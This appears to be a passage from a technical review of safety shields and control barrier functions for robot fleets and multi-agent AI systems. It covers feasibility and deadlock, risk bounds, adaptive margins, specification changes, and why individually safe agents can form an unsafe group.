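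Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which dates from the 1980s. According to Choi and colleagues, TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, also rely on the assumption that no more than two aircraft are involved in any one conflict. This is normally true because traffic planning keeps aircraft well apart long before the onboard system has to act. Dense, on-demand air-taxi traffic would make the assumption harder to maintain, particularly if central traffic control failed.

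### Fast solvers and missing solutions

Pairwise constraints are quick to compute. In a group of 50 robots, each one solves a small optimisation problem with 49 constraints, one for each other robot. Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, timed this for agents that start on a circle with a radius of 5 m and cross to the opposite side. With 50 agents, each problem took less than 7 milliseconds on average.

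That figure doesn't show whether the problems had solutions, and Malik reports no collision or infeasibility rate for the 50-agent crossing. The safety tests in the same paper had only two agents, which had to stay at least 1 m apart. Fifty agents spaced evenly around that circle start about 0.63 m from their neighbours, so they would break the same rule before they moved.

Malik's method is mainly meant to make shields robust to faulty clocks. Some CBFs use a margin that changes over time, and when a robot's clock jumps backwards, the margin grows and the constraint may become impossible to satisfy. Malik replaces this margin with a fixed distance. For two agents that each move at up to 1 m/s, protecting a 1 m separation for 0.35 seconds takes 0.7 m of extra distance, or 1.7 m in total. The fixed distance removes one cause of infeasibility, but not conflicts between neighbours.

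In *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make coordination less demanding by letting agents disconnect from their network while their estimates of the system's state are accurate enough. The number of calculations doubled with each added agent in an earlier version, but it grows in proportion to the group's size in the new one. They tested it on four connected microgrids, which are small local power networks. Reducing the number of calculations does not resolve conflicting constraints either.

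Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured infeasibility directly in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*. They simulated teams of 10, 20 and 30 robots in an area of 11 by 11 m, mixing robots that could move in any direction, robots that steered like cars, and robots that could only drive forwards. Splitting the responsibility for avoiding a collision equally between two robots suits such a team badly, because a robot that can only drive forwards may be unable to do its half while a more agile neighbour could do more.

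Their method gives a larger share of each pair's constraint to the robot that can more easily return to its intended motion afterwards. A second step, called clipping, adjusts the shares so that neither robot gets more than it can physically deliver, whenever such a division exists. They counted how often a robot's problem had no solution, as a percentage of all the robots' time steps:

| Division of responsibility, 30 robots | All robots | Forward-only robots |
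|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 3.48% | 13.47% |
| Shares based on capability | 2.29% | 8.86% |
| Shares based on capability, with clipping | 1.92% | 6.62% |

Better sharing removed about a third of the failures, and adding clipping raised the reduction to 45%. But the share of problems with no solution grew with team size under every method. With the full method, it rose from 0.84% for 20 robots to 1.92% for 30. A team of 30 has to solve 600 of these problems a second, so about 12 a second had no solution.

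Safety violations also rose with team size. The full method averaged 0.1 violations per run with 10 robots, 1.2 with 20 and 5.1 with 30. From the smallest team to the largest, the number of pairs grew about tenfold and the number of violations about fiftyfold. Most violations were shallow, with robots an average of 1.8 cm too close in the largest team. Kim and colleagues prove that each pair stays safe, but they state that this holds only while every robot's problem has a solution.

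Suppose the three robots on a line keep the same speeds but are 4.5 m apart instead of 3 m. With the CBF parameter α set to 1, the closing speed of each neighbouring pair must fall by 0.5 m/s every second. If each pair splits this change equally, B must speed up at 0.25 m/s² for one neighbour and slow down at 0.25 m/s² for the other, which it can't do at the same time. If A instead brakes at 0.5 m/s² and C accelerates at 0.5 m/s², B can hold its speed, and all the constraints hold at that moment. Choosing this split requires considering both of B's neighbours together. Kim and colleagues' rule compares only the two members of a pair, so it may still give three identical robots equal halves. They leave coordination among all of a robot's neighbours to future work.

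A robot also needs a fallback for when it finds no solution. In these simulations it braked as hard as possible, which is sensible when the danger is ahead. In the original example, with gaps of 3 m, braking would make B's situation with A worse. If A and B both braked fully, they would keep closing at 2 m/s and collide after half a second.

Designers can avoid relying on neighbours' cooperation by assuming the neighbours will move in the most dangerous way possible. Kim and colleagues tested an existing CBF of this kind. With 30 robots, it had only 1.4 violations per run, but most of the robots froze on the way and just 1% reached their goals.

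### Robots that stop and stay stopped

Even when every robot's problem has a solution, the robots may deadlock, like the two at the doorway that both had to wait.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) presents a controller for robots that drive along straight corridors through a shared crossing. Its safety specification allows at most one robot at a time in a central zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distance. The researchers combine the constraints for all pairs of robots into a single barrier function and add a preference about who yields to the quantity that the controller minimises.

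A table called the yielding matrix stores these preferences as two numbers for each pair of robots. If Robot 1's number is 2 and Robot 2's is 1, the controller lowers its total penalty by giving Robot 1 more acceleration, so Robot 2 tends to slow down. This is not a fixed right of way, and the controller can let Robot 2 go first if circumstances change.

Rostomyan and colleagues prove that deadlock cannot occur under two conditions. Each robot's ordinary controller must command it to move forwards from a standstill, and at least one robot must have the larger number in its pairing with every other robot. Suppose all the robots have stopped before the crossing. The barrier constraint does not limit their accelerations at that moment, because a robot's stopping distance does not begin to grow immediately when it starts from rest. The favoured robot's own controller and the yielding term both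 push it forwards, so it accelerates and the standstill ends.

The controller also avoids infeasibility because it may relax the barrier constraint when the brakes are too weak to satisfy it exactly. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the relaxation has an upper limit and enlarge the safety margin to absorb it. Part of the relaxation comes from the limits of the brakes, and no choice of settings can remove that part.

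In the simulations, swapping the two numbers reversed the order in which two robots crossed. When the favoured robot broke down 10 m before the centre, the other went through first. The theorem covers any number of robots, but the simulations had only two. The controller has to collect every robot's state centrally. The theorem applies only to fixed corridors, where robots can speed up or slow down but not turn, and it sets no limit on how long a robot may have to wait.

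### Letting a safe agent give up margin

A rule that every agent must become safer at every step can prevent a group from recovering. Suppose a car approaches the back of a platoon too fast to stop in time. The last car in the platoon could make room by moving closer to the car in front of it, but the rule forbids this because it would reduce that car's own safety margin.

Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, relax the rule for individual agents but keep it for the group. Each agent has a violation score, which is zero when it is safe and rises as it moves further outside its safe set. If the approaching car has a score of 4 and the car ahead has 0, the first score may fall to 2 while the second rises to 1, because the total drops from 4 to 3. Each agent gets an allowance for missing its own improvement target, and the allowances must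 add up to zero or less. Ohnemus and colleagues prove that the total then keeps falling until all the agents are safe, provided the group starts in a region from which it can recover.

Planning ahead enlarges that region. At each step, the agents jointly look for a sequence of movements that keeps the total violation as small as possible and ends in a state covered by the simpler rule. Before a new agent joins, the same calculation can show whether the larger group would recover and whether any agent would exceed its limit on temporary violation.

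In simulation, platoons of 5 and 40 cars recovered after two cars started in contact with the cars in front, even though every car's ordinary controller kept commanding full acceleration. The estimated computing time stayed roughly constant as the platoon grew, assuming that all cars compute in parallel and that messages take no time. The calculation averaged 15 rounds of exchange between neighbours per step, which would be about 150 rounds a second at ten steps a second.

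The researchers also tested a platoon of miniature cars by having another car join at the back at high speed. The cars temporarily came closer than their 0.8 m limit, then recovered their spacing. A central solver did the computing for this test, and the researchers switched off the admission check to allow extreme cases.

This guarantee, unlike forward invariance, allows the group to leave the safe set as long as it returns, which makes sense for a spacing rule but not for a rule against crashes. To prevent crashes, designers have to set the spacing limit far enough from contact that the largest permitted violation is still harmless.

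### A barrier function for any number of agents

In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that barrier functions can protect very large groups. They trained a system with 8 agents and ran it with more than 1,000 without retraining. They also proved a safety theorem that holds for groups of any size.

A graph control barrier function (GCBF) takes in the states of all an agent's nearby neighbours together, rather than one pair at a time, and returns a single number for that agent. Every agent uses the same function. If the function is valid, at least one agent's number is negative in every state where conflicting pairwise constraints make a violation unavoidable. A group that starts with all its numbers at zero or above therefore never enters such a state.

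The theorem covers any group size because the function depends only on what lies within an agent's sensing radius. Only a limited number of agents fit into that space without colliding, and that limit stays the same as the group grows. Zhang and colleagues also require a neighbour's influence to fade to zero at the edge of the radius. Otherwise the function's value could jump when an agent entered the radius, and the usual argument that the value can never fall below zero would fail.

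Their tests compared the system with hand-built CBFs, reinforcement learning and other methods. It improved the safety rate by about 5% for agents with simple linear dynamics and by more than 30% for agents with nonlinear dynamics. It outperformed the best hand-built CBF by up to 20% in groups of up to 256 agents, and the leading reinforcement learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024 agents. Its success rate, which also depends on agents reaching their goals, was over 95% in crowded two-dimensional spaces with obstacles. With complex nonlinear dynamics it was over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the researchers' previous version. Eight real drones also swapped positions safely.

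These are large improvements, but if the theorem had applied to the tested system, the safety rate would have been 100% from every starting state the theorem covers. The theorem assumes that the function is a valid GCBF, which means that in every possible state, all the agents have commands that keep their values of the function from falling too fast. It therefore assumes feasibility, the condition that fails when pairwise constraints conflict.

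Training produces only a candidate barrier function. A neural network learns it from sampled states, with a penalty wherever the barrier condition fails. When the penalty reaches zero, the condition holds at the samples but may still fail between them. The labels that mark whether a state is recoverable are also approximate. The program assigns them by simulating the current controller for a limited number of steps and checking whether the agents stay safe, so it can miss later collisions.

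Training with 8 agents also means that no agent in the training data has more than seven neighbours. An agent in a dense swarm of 1,000 may have more if its sensing radius has room for them. The theorem would cover these larger neighbourhoods if the function were valid there, but confirming that would require checking the network over all possible neighbourhoods. Choi and colleagues describe certifying learned safe sets as an open research topic.

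## What happens to the guarantee when learners and objectives change

Even a barrier function that held for every possible neighbourhood would describe one set of agents under one set of rules, and a working fleet keeps neither for long. In a warehouse, the operator may retrain a robot to finish its rounds faster, a supplier may update the robots around it, and the safety manager may decide that all of them must stay further from people. All of these are updates, but they affect different conditions of the guarantee:

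| Change | Conditions it affects | Work it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The shielded learner gets a new objective | None directly | None on the shield, but the conditions must hold wherever the learner may now go |
| The neighbours change their behaviour | Model, and through it feasibility | A new model of the neighbours and a new recoverable set |
| The safety specification changes | Specification and feasibility, sometimes observation | New safe and recoverable sets, and a safe moment to switch |

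### A new objective for the learner

Wan and colleagues prove when a team can retrain a learner without repeating the safety argument. Their separation theorem covers a worst-case learner, which has access to the true state even when the shield has only noisy readings. This learner also has access to the list of actions the shield will allow and can plan its choices over the whole run. Changing a real learner's objective cannot make it more dangerous than this worst case.

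The theorem concerns a shield that computes a set of allowed actions before checking any proposal. If the learner proposes an action outside the set, a verified fallback such as braking takes over. An action is unsafe if it breaks the specification or leads to a state where the fallback can no longer protect the machine. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst learner's chance of carrying out an unsafe action equals the chance that the set contains one. The two are equal because the machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the set, and a learner that knows the true state can pick an unsafe action whenever the set contains one.

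The robot moving at 2 m/s has a sensor that reads 3.5 m and may be off by a metre, so the wall could be as close as 2.5 m. To be recoverable half a second later in that case, the robot has to brake at about 0.47 m/s² or harder, so the set contains the accelerations from −1 to −0.47 m/s². The shield blocks any other acceleration the learner proposes, however many it tries. The remaining risk is that the sensor is off by more than a metre.

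Many systems instead test each proposed action separately, for example with a learned critic or a batch of simulations. If an action fails the test, the planner usually tries another. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. If every candidate is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes in k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50.

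Ordinary retrying can get an unsafe action past the test, even if the planner isn't looking for gaps. How fast the risk grows depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test makes the same mistake on every candidate, the risk stays at 5%, but in the worst case it reaches 50% after 10 tries. Using a set of allowed actions avoids this problem because the set's error rate covers all its actions at once. Control barrier functions and synthesised shields already produce such sets, provided they have the full state and a correct model. The classical simplex architecture checks only one proposal per step, so the planner cannot retry.

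A new objective can still expose existing faults in the shield's model. Engineers usually trust a model because it has worked in the places where the machine has already been. If the robot's old route stayed on dry floor, nobody may have noticed that the model assumes dry-floor braking. A new reward for shortcuts may then send the robot across a wet loading bay, where it takes longer to stop. The theorem remains true, but it guarantees safety only where the model is accurate.

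### How risk adds up over a run

For a run of many decisions, Wan and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance of a violation:

chance of a violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

Each term covers a different kind of failure:

- Γ is the chance that, at some point in the run, the true state lies outside the range of states that the shield considers possible.
- εₜ is the chance that the shield's computation at decision t lets in an action that is not safe for that whole range. The sign Σ adds these chances over all decisions.
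- η is the chance that the proof made at design time fails, for example because the fallback does not work as the designers showed.

Suppose Γ is 0.1%, η is 0.05%, and εₜ is one in a million for each of 1,000 decisions. The εₜ terms add up to 0.1%, so the limit is 0.25%. This limit applies to every learner, even if an operator swaps the learner halfway through the run. A poor learner makes the fallback take over more often but does not raise the limit.

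Wan and colleagues recommend computing the allowed set by a fixed calculation with no random sampling. If that calculation is correct, every εₜ is zero and only Γ and η remain. The length of the run then matters only through those two terms.

Γ is easy to underestimate because it must jointly cover all the quantities the shield relies on, whereas engineers often estimate each one separately. If 13 independent quantities are each inside their own range 95% of the time, all 13 are inside together only 51% of the time. A robot that tracks several neighbours soon has that many quantities to estimate.

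The sensors add a limit of their own. Wan and colleagues' result about an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, when both produce identical readings, also has a form for readings that differ somewhat:

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the limit on the shield's chance of including any unsafe action when the state is the unsafe one, and β is the limit on its chance of withholding the action when it is safe. The third term, δ, measures how well the readings separate the two states, from 0 if each reading is equally likely in both states to 1 if the readings always distinguish them. If δ is 0.6 and the designer accepts a risk ᾱ of 1%, then β is at least 0.39, so the designer cannot promise to offer the action more than 61% of the time when it is safe.

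### Neighbours that learn

The separation theorem places no limits on the shield's own learner, but it requires the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, to stay fixed. In a group, those probabilities also depend on how the neighbours choose their actions.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 2 m/s, and the first robot's shield relies on both starting to brake when they are 4 m apart. The second robot's supplier then retrains it to save time, and it now starts braking at 3 m. The first robot still brakes at 4 m. When the second robot starts braking, the two need another 3.5 m to stop but have only 3 m left, so they collide.

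The first robot may be unable to detect the change in time. A retrained robot usually looks the same as the old version until it fails to brake, so δ is close to zero when the decision matters. A message giving the neighbour's software version would raise δ, provided the shield had a model of how each version behaves.

A worst-case model of the neighbours, such as the drone shield's assumption that the second drone was hostile, stays valid after they learn, but a shield built on it allows few actions. The shield can allow more if it relies on a model of how the neighbours have actually behaved, but that model stops being valid when their behaviour changes.

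*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) combines a worst-case filter with one that relies on cooperation. Each agent sees the whole state but not the other agents' next actions. The worst-case filter assumes that the others will choose the most harmful actions available. If at least one agent finds an action that meets the safety condition under this assumption, the condition holds for the whole group at that step, whatever the others do. Near the edge of the safe set, there may be no such action.

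The agents then switch to the second filter, which keeps each of them close to a policy known to be safe. This filter always has a solution, but it protects the group only if every agent complies. If one agent stops complying, the group loses that protection near the edge, where the group needs it most.

In simulations with two to four agents, violations increased with the number of agents and fell as the researchers made the filter more cautious. The guarantee is a probability that shrinks with each additional step. At the setting the researchers tested, the formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step, so the results show how the filter performs in practice, not how strong its guarantee is. Lederer and colleagues say the filter suits only small groups, because each agent needs the full state and the worst-case calculation quickly becomes harder as the number of agents grows.

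### Margins measured from behaviour

Designers who want a less restrictive shield can base its margin on how neighbours have behaved, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Engineers record how far a predictor's forecasts were from the neighbours' actual behaviour, sort the errors, and choose a margin that covers, say, 90% of them. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the next error will fall within the margin with a probability of about 90%, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

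Using the margin can break that requirement. A car with a smaller margin drives closer to pedestrians, who react, so the recorded errors no longer describe their behavior. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. They measure the errors again under the new controller, adjust the margin and repeat. The margin settles if each change to it causes a smaller change in the next round. In simulations with two and three agents, their method's success rate was up to 9.6% higher than that of other conformal methods. The safety guarantee they aim for applies to the margin once it has settled.

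Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain a guarantee for every round by adding an allowance for the reaction that the next update will cause:

new margin ≥ measured error + κ × change in the margin

κ is an upper bound on how strongly the neighbours' movements respond to a change in the margin. In one simulation, a drone flew among five others with a κ of 0.6 and a very cautious starting margin of 8 m. The first batch of flights gave a measured error of about 1.31 m. Cutting the margin straight to 1.31 m would have ignored the neighbours' reaction to the change. The rule accounts for this reaction by adding κ times the change in margin to the measured error. The smallest margin it allows is therefore 3.82 m, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) ≈ 3.82. After further rounds, the margin settled at about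 1 m.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin around its predicted path in 90% of runs. The margin met this target with the allowance. Measuring the margin only once cut the share of runs that did so to nearly zero. Remeasuring it every round without the allowance had the same effect, and the share recovered only after the margin stopped changing. Margins measured once were about 30% smaller and let the car drive more efficiently, but they no longer had a valid guarantee.

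These figures measure departures from the margin, not collisions. In the drone test, every method avoided all collisions, with or without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned alongside similar collision-avoiding drones and hardly changed their behaviour. The allowance therefore matters most where neighbours react strongly.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams that adjust their margins together. Robots on the same mission influence one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore combines the errors of all robots of one type into a single score per mission and treats each mission as one data point. The robots compute the margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

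In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together. Each drone's real lifting force differed from the commanded force, and the margin had to cover the largest difference during a mission. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.159 for the light drones and 1.481 for the heavy ones. The light drones' margin covered the errors in 99.93% of missions and the heavy drones' margin in 96.11%, against a target of 90%. If no new margin satisfies the rule, the team returns to its initial margins, which the designers must already know to be valid.

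All these methods handle agents that react to an update by a fixed rule, but a neighbour that learns can change that rule. The value of κ depends on a limit on how strongly the neighbours respond. Retraining can push their response past that limit, and it can also invalidate the cautious margin that the team falls back on. The car test used 1,000 runs to measure each update, so a neighbour that retrained more often than once every 1,000 runs would have changed before the measurements were complete.

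### Shields that update their own model

A shield can also improve its model while it runs. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets designers prove safety for a model with adjustable limits on its unknowns. During operation, a separate module uses observations to narrow those limits, and the shield uses the new values.

Narrowing the limits suits a quantity that stays the same, such as the strength of a machine's own brakes on a given floor. If the unknown quantity is a neighbour's braking habit, the narrower limits describe its past behaviour, and after retraining it may fall outside them. A shield that had narrowed its limits would then be at greater risk than one that had learned nothing about the neighbour.

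*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) says that methods that adapt the learned model to data can provide provable safety if formal guarantees on the model's accuracy are available. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models of decisions with uncertain outcomes.) Such guarantees are hardest to give just after a neighbour changes, when the shield has the least data about the new behaviour. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an adaptive driving shield using measures tied to the switch in conditions, such as early violations and peak risk. An average over the whole drive could hide a burst of violations at the switch.

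Designers can avoid predicting a learning neighbour's behaviour if they rely only on what its shield enforces. Contracts work this way, and so does Distributed Simplex, which every agent must run. The neighbour can then pursue any objective, because retraining does not change what its shield permits.

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) enforces limits while a whole group learns. At the upper level, agents learn which skills to use so that they cooperate, and at the lower level, each agent learns to carry out its skills under barrier constraints that apply during and after training. The paper reports success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated road networks with many agents. This is strong performance, but it is weaker than a guarantee for every run. The method also assumes that each constraint already holds when it first applies, and a neighbour that arrives too fast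 could violate that assumption.

### A new safety specification

Suppose the rule for the robot changes from "never hit the wall" to "stay at least 1 m from the wall". At 2 m/s, the robot now has to start braking 3 m away instead of 2 m. If the new rule takes effect when the robot is 2.5 m from the wall, full braking stops it 0.5 m from the wall. The robot was in the old recoverable set but is outside the new one, so no shield can prevent the violation. The operator has to delay the switch or accept a temporary breach. Relaxing a rule doesn't cause this problem, because every state recoverable under the stricter rule is also recoverable under the looser one.

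When the safety rule changes, the designers' work depends on the type of shield. For a synthesised shield, they have to solve the safety game again. For a control barrier function (CBF), they need a new function and a proof that the machine's controls are strong enough to satisfy it. For a simplex architecture, they have to move the switching boundary and verify that the baseline controller meets the new rule. A new rule may also require new sensors. For example, a shield that must keep a machine further from people than from shelves has to tell them apart.

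*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prepare for some of these changes. The robot in the paper sees only nearby obstacles, so its specification changes whenever a new one comes into view. On the coarsest grid, the visible area has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible specifications. The researchers compute one shield in advance for an obstacle in each cell, then combine the relevant shields while the robot is moving, which avoids preparing a shield for every specification.

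The combined shield starts with the actions that all the relevant shields allow, but this can leave the robot with no allowed action. Suppose it approaches a fork too fast to stop, and both branches are blocked. The shield for each obstacle allows only the other branch, so the two shields have no allowed action in common. The algorithm removes such states, and then every state from which the robot could not be sure of avoiding them. This search is faster than computing a new shield from scratch, because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

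Preparing the shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. In 70 random navigation problems for each grid, an update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. The robots never broke the specification, but they sometimes got stuck.

Even with a faster update, the handover from the old shield to the new one can be unsafe. Corsi and colleagues make each shield treat everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle, so the robot always has a way to stay within the area it has seen. If the new shield does not cover the robot's current state, the old one remains in use until a later shield does. They prove that with this method the robot stays safe and always has an allowed action.

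The simulated robot chose an action every 0.1 seconds, but many of the shield updates took longer than that. A real robot could keep using its old shield while it waited, because the old guarantee still holds when the obstacles do not move. The proof depends on that condition, so it does not cover other moving robots. If one of them drives into space the old shield treated as free, that shield is no longer valid. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

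Their method also covers only combinations of rules that the designers listed beforehand. Feng and colleagues' shield can update its information during operation, but not its safety condition. Designers still have to run a new computation for an unforeseen rule and find a safe time to introduce it. In a fleet, the shields may also have to change together, which is why agents with certified contracts switch only between episodes. Where a brief breach is harmless, a recovery guarantee like the one Ohnemus and colleagues prove for platoons could ensure that the agents reach the new safe set after the switch.

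### The same risk across a fleet

Wan and colleagues' limit applies to one shielded machine, but a fleet operator also needs to know the chance that at least one machine fails. A natural extension is to add up the limits for all the machines, though this is an inference from their result that they don't prove.

Suppose 100 robots each make 1,000 decisions, and each decision has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The fleet makes 100,000 decisions, so the chance of at least one failure is at most 10%. If each robot makes two decisions per second, this takes a little over eight minutes. After about 83 minutes, the upper bound reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of failure.

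Adding the failure chances of all the decisions in the first eight minutes gives an upper limit of 10%, which is only slightly pessimistic. If each decision had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in that time would be 9.5%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the designers would need a failure chance of one in 100 million per decision.

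Removing randomness from the shields' calculations would eliminate the part of the risk that grows with each decision, but not the part that grows with the number of robots. If Γ and η together total 0.1% per robot per shift, the upper limit for 100 robots is again 10%. Adding the robots' risks still gives a valid upper limit when failures are linked, for example because all the shields contain the same faulty model. The chance of at least one failure may then be much lower than the sum, but many robots could fail together.

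Adding the robots' figures together works only if each figure holds whatever the other robots do. Wan and colleagues warn that this may not be true with several shields on separate channels, because what one shield can infer may depend on how another would act in situations the first cannot see. If a supplier's update makes the shared model wrong, the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies to any robot that meets the updated ones.

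## Whether safe agents make a safe group

A safety test on a single agent shows only what that agent does on its own, so it rarely establishes that the agent will be safe whatever the other agents do. An operator who buys ten agents that all passed such a test therefore cannot conclude that the ten are safe together. The same is true of software agents and robots.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

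1. Each agent is safe alone, meaning that it cannot bring about a forbidden outcome with what it has.
2. A group is safe only if its members cannot bring about a forbidden outcome with everything they have between them.
3. Some forbidden outcomes need contributions from several agents.
4. Therefore, every agent can be safe alone while the group is unsafe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an objection has to dispute one of them. Whether safe agents make a safe group depends largely on what "safe alone" means. Each robot at the doorway is safe alone because a collision requires two robots. If "safe" meant "safe whatever the other agents do", a group of safe agents would be safe too, but agents that cautious may never get through the door.

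Judging a group by what it can reach is also cautious, because a group may have everything it needs to cause a forbidden outcome and never do so. Shield designers are cautious in the same way when they plan for the worst possible learner.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives a general reason to expect that some outcomes need several agents: agents with complementary skills, data and tools can solve problems together that none of them could solve alone. This applies to harmful tasks as well as useful ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) therefore proposes aligning the whole system of interacting agents as well as each model.

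### Two capabilities that unlock a third

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem about capabilities. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database or booking a flight. Rules define which capabilities make others available. In one of Spera's examples, a travel assistant can work out the best price only once it has the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels.

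A rule like this, with two or more inputs, is called a conjunctive hyperedge. It is "conjunctive" because all of its inputs must be present. In graph theory, an edge joins two points and a hyperedge can join more.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything available after applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where the designer forbids f. Its one rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f available.

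| Capabilities held | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | Yes |
| u₂ | u₂ | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

If one agent holds u₁ and another holds u₂, both pass any test of what they can reach alone, and the pair fails.

A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), applies this to customer service at a telecoms company. The capabilities to read a customer's billing history and to read payment records together make it possible to export account data in bulk, which the company forbids. An agent with only one of these capabilities cannot export the data.

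### Why pairwise links miss the danger

Engineers often draw dependencies as an ordinary graph, in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. Such a graph cannot represent the telecoms rule. Drawing arrows from both billing history and payment records to the bulk export would make each agent look dangerous alone, while leaving them out would make the export look unreachable even for the pair. The designer could add a point for "both together", but that point would have to require both inputs, which is itself a conjunctive rule.

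If single arrows described every dependency, testing agents one at a time would be enough. Anything the group could reach would lie at the end of a chain starting from one capability, and the agent with that capability could follow the whole chain alone.

Testing agents in pairs is not enough either. If a forbidden outcome needs three capabilities and three agents hold one each, no pair can cause it, but all three together can.

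Spera looked for conjunctive rules in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks. The rules appeared in 47.4% of the records from one benchmark and 36.5% from the other, or 42.6% overall. An automatic procedure identified many of these dependencies, and its results have yet to be checked against independently labelled data. The overall figure also includes ordinary dependencies, like the one between flights, hotels and prices, so it shows that capabilities often combine in this way but does not measure how often the result is dangerous.

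### No list of approved agents

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that for agents that run programs and send each other messages, there is no set of agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both members are in the set. An operator who keeps a list of approved agents and allows any combination of them will therefore allow at least one unsafe pair or exclude at least one safe pair.

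This is the product property again, applied to agents instead of actions. An operator who relies on a list of approved agents must either reject some safe pairs or admit some unsafe ones.

The proof covers all possible agents, but a list may still work for a particular fleet, for example if the agents in that fleet cannot affect one another. The operator could not establish this by testing the agents one by one and would need separate evidence.

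### What the counterexample refutes

Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is simple and that the mathematics is not new. Logicians know the same effect from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into harmful ones. But even a simple counterexample refutes the claim that testing every component in isolation certifies the assembled system.

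Spera also argues that better component design cannot repair the failure. This is true only if the agents pool their capabilities, as the model assumes, so that the whole group can use the records the payment agent reads once it joins. If the payment agent's software instead guaranteed to show payment records only to the account holder, the billing agent would never receive them. The rule would then lack an input, and the group could not perform the bulk export. A contract can state this guarantee, and the billing agent's safety proof can assume it.

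One difference Spera names is that contract methods check a fixed system against a stated property, whereas the closure describes everything a growing group can reach. The other is that no component in the counterexample breaks a guarantee. Both points are correct, but neither shows that contracts fail. The components had no guarantees about each other to break, and Spera's method also requires someone to state beforehand what is forbidden.

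*AgentRFC* (2026) describes a similar gap between communication protocols. One protocol may let agents call tools while another lets them delegate tasks, and each may have its own security properties. Those properties can fail when a bridge passes output from one protocol into decisions made under the other. A contract for the bridge would need to state what each side may assume about the data it receives.

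### Checking what the whole group can reach

The theorem also doesn't rule out checking the assembled system, and Spera provides a program that does this. It pools the capabilities of all the agents, finds the rules whose inputs are all present, and adds what those rules make available. These additions may complete the inputs of other rules, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. The group is safe if the result contains nothing forbidden.

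Checking a group with n capabilities and m rules of at most k inputs each takes about n + mk steps. The telecoms example has 12 capabilities and six rules with up to two inputs, so it takes about 24 steps. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three inputs would take about 16,000. One check of the full group also covers every smaller group within it, because removing an agent never makes anything new reachable.

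This check takes far less computation than a joint shield, which becomes impractical beyond a handful of robots. The model treats a capability as permanent once the group has it, so it does not track positions, timing or the order of events. The check would therefore reject the two robots at the doorway because both are able to go, even if they had a good rule for taking turns.

A check can take behaviour into account, but it needs much more computation. Franco and Gershenson consider agents with limited memory and time-limited tools, in a setting where a program can recognise each dangerous request. If every agent can be in at most N different situations, simulating n agents for Nⁿ steps is enough to determine whether the group is safe from a given starting point, because by then the group must have stopped or begun to repeat itself. With only 1,000 situations per agent, this means up to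 a million steps for two agents and 10³⁰ for ten.

### When agents join, leave or gain capabilities

Groups of software agents can change during a single task. The companion paper gives rules for when a change calls for a new check:

| Change | What the group can reach | New safety check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent joins | The same or more | Needed |
| An agent leaves | The same or less | Not needed |
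| A new rule appears, but the group lacks one of its inputs | The same for now | Only look at the rule's inputs |
| A new rule appears, and the group has all its inputs | The same or more | Needed |
| A rule disappears | The same or less | Not needed |

A new rule might come from a new tool that combines data the agents already have.

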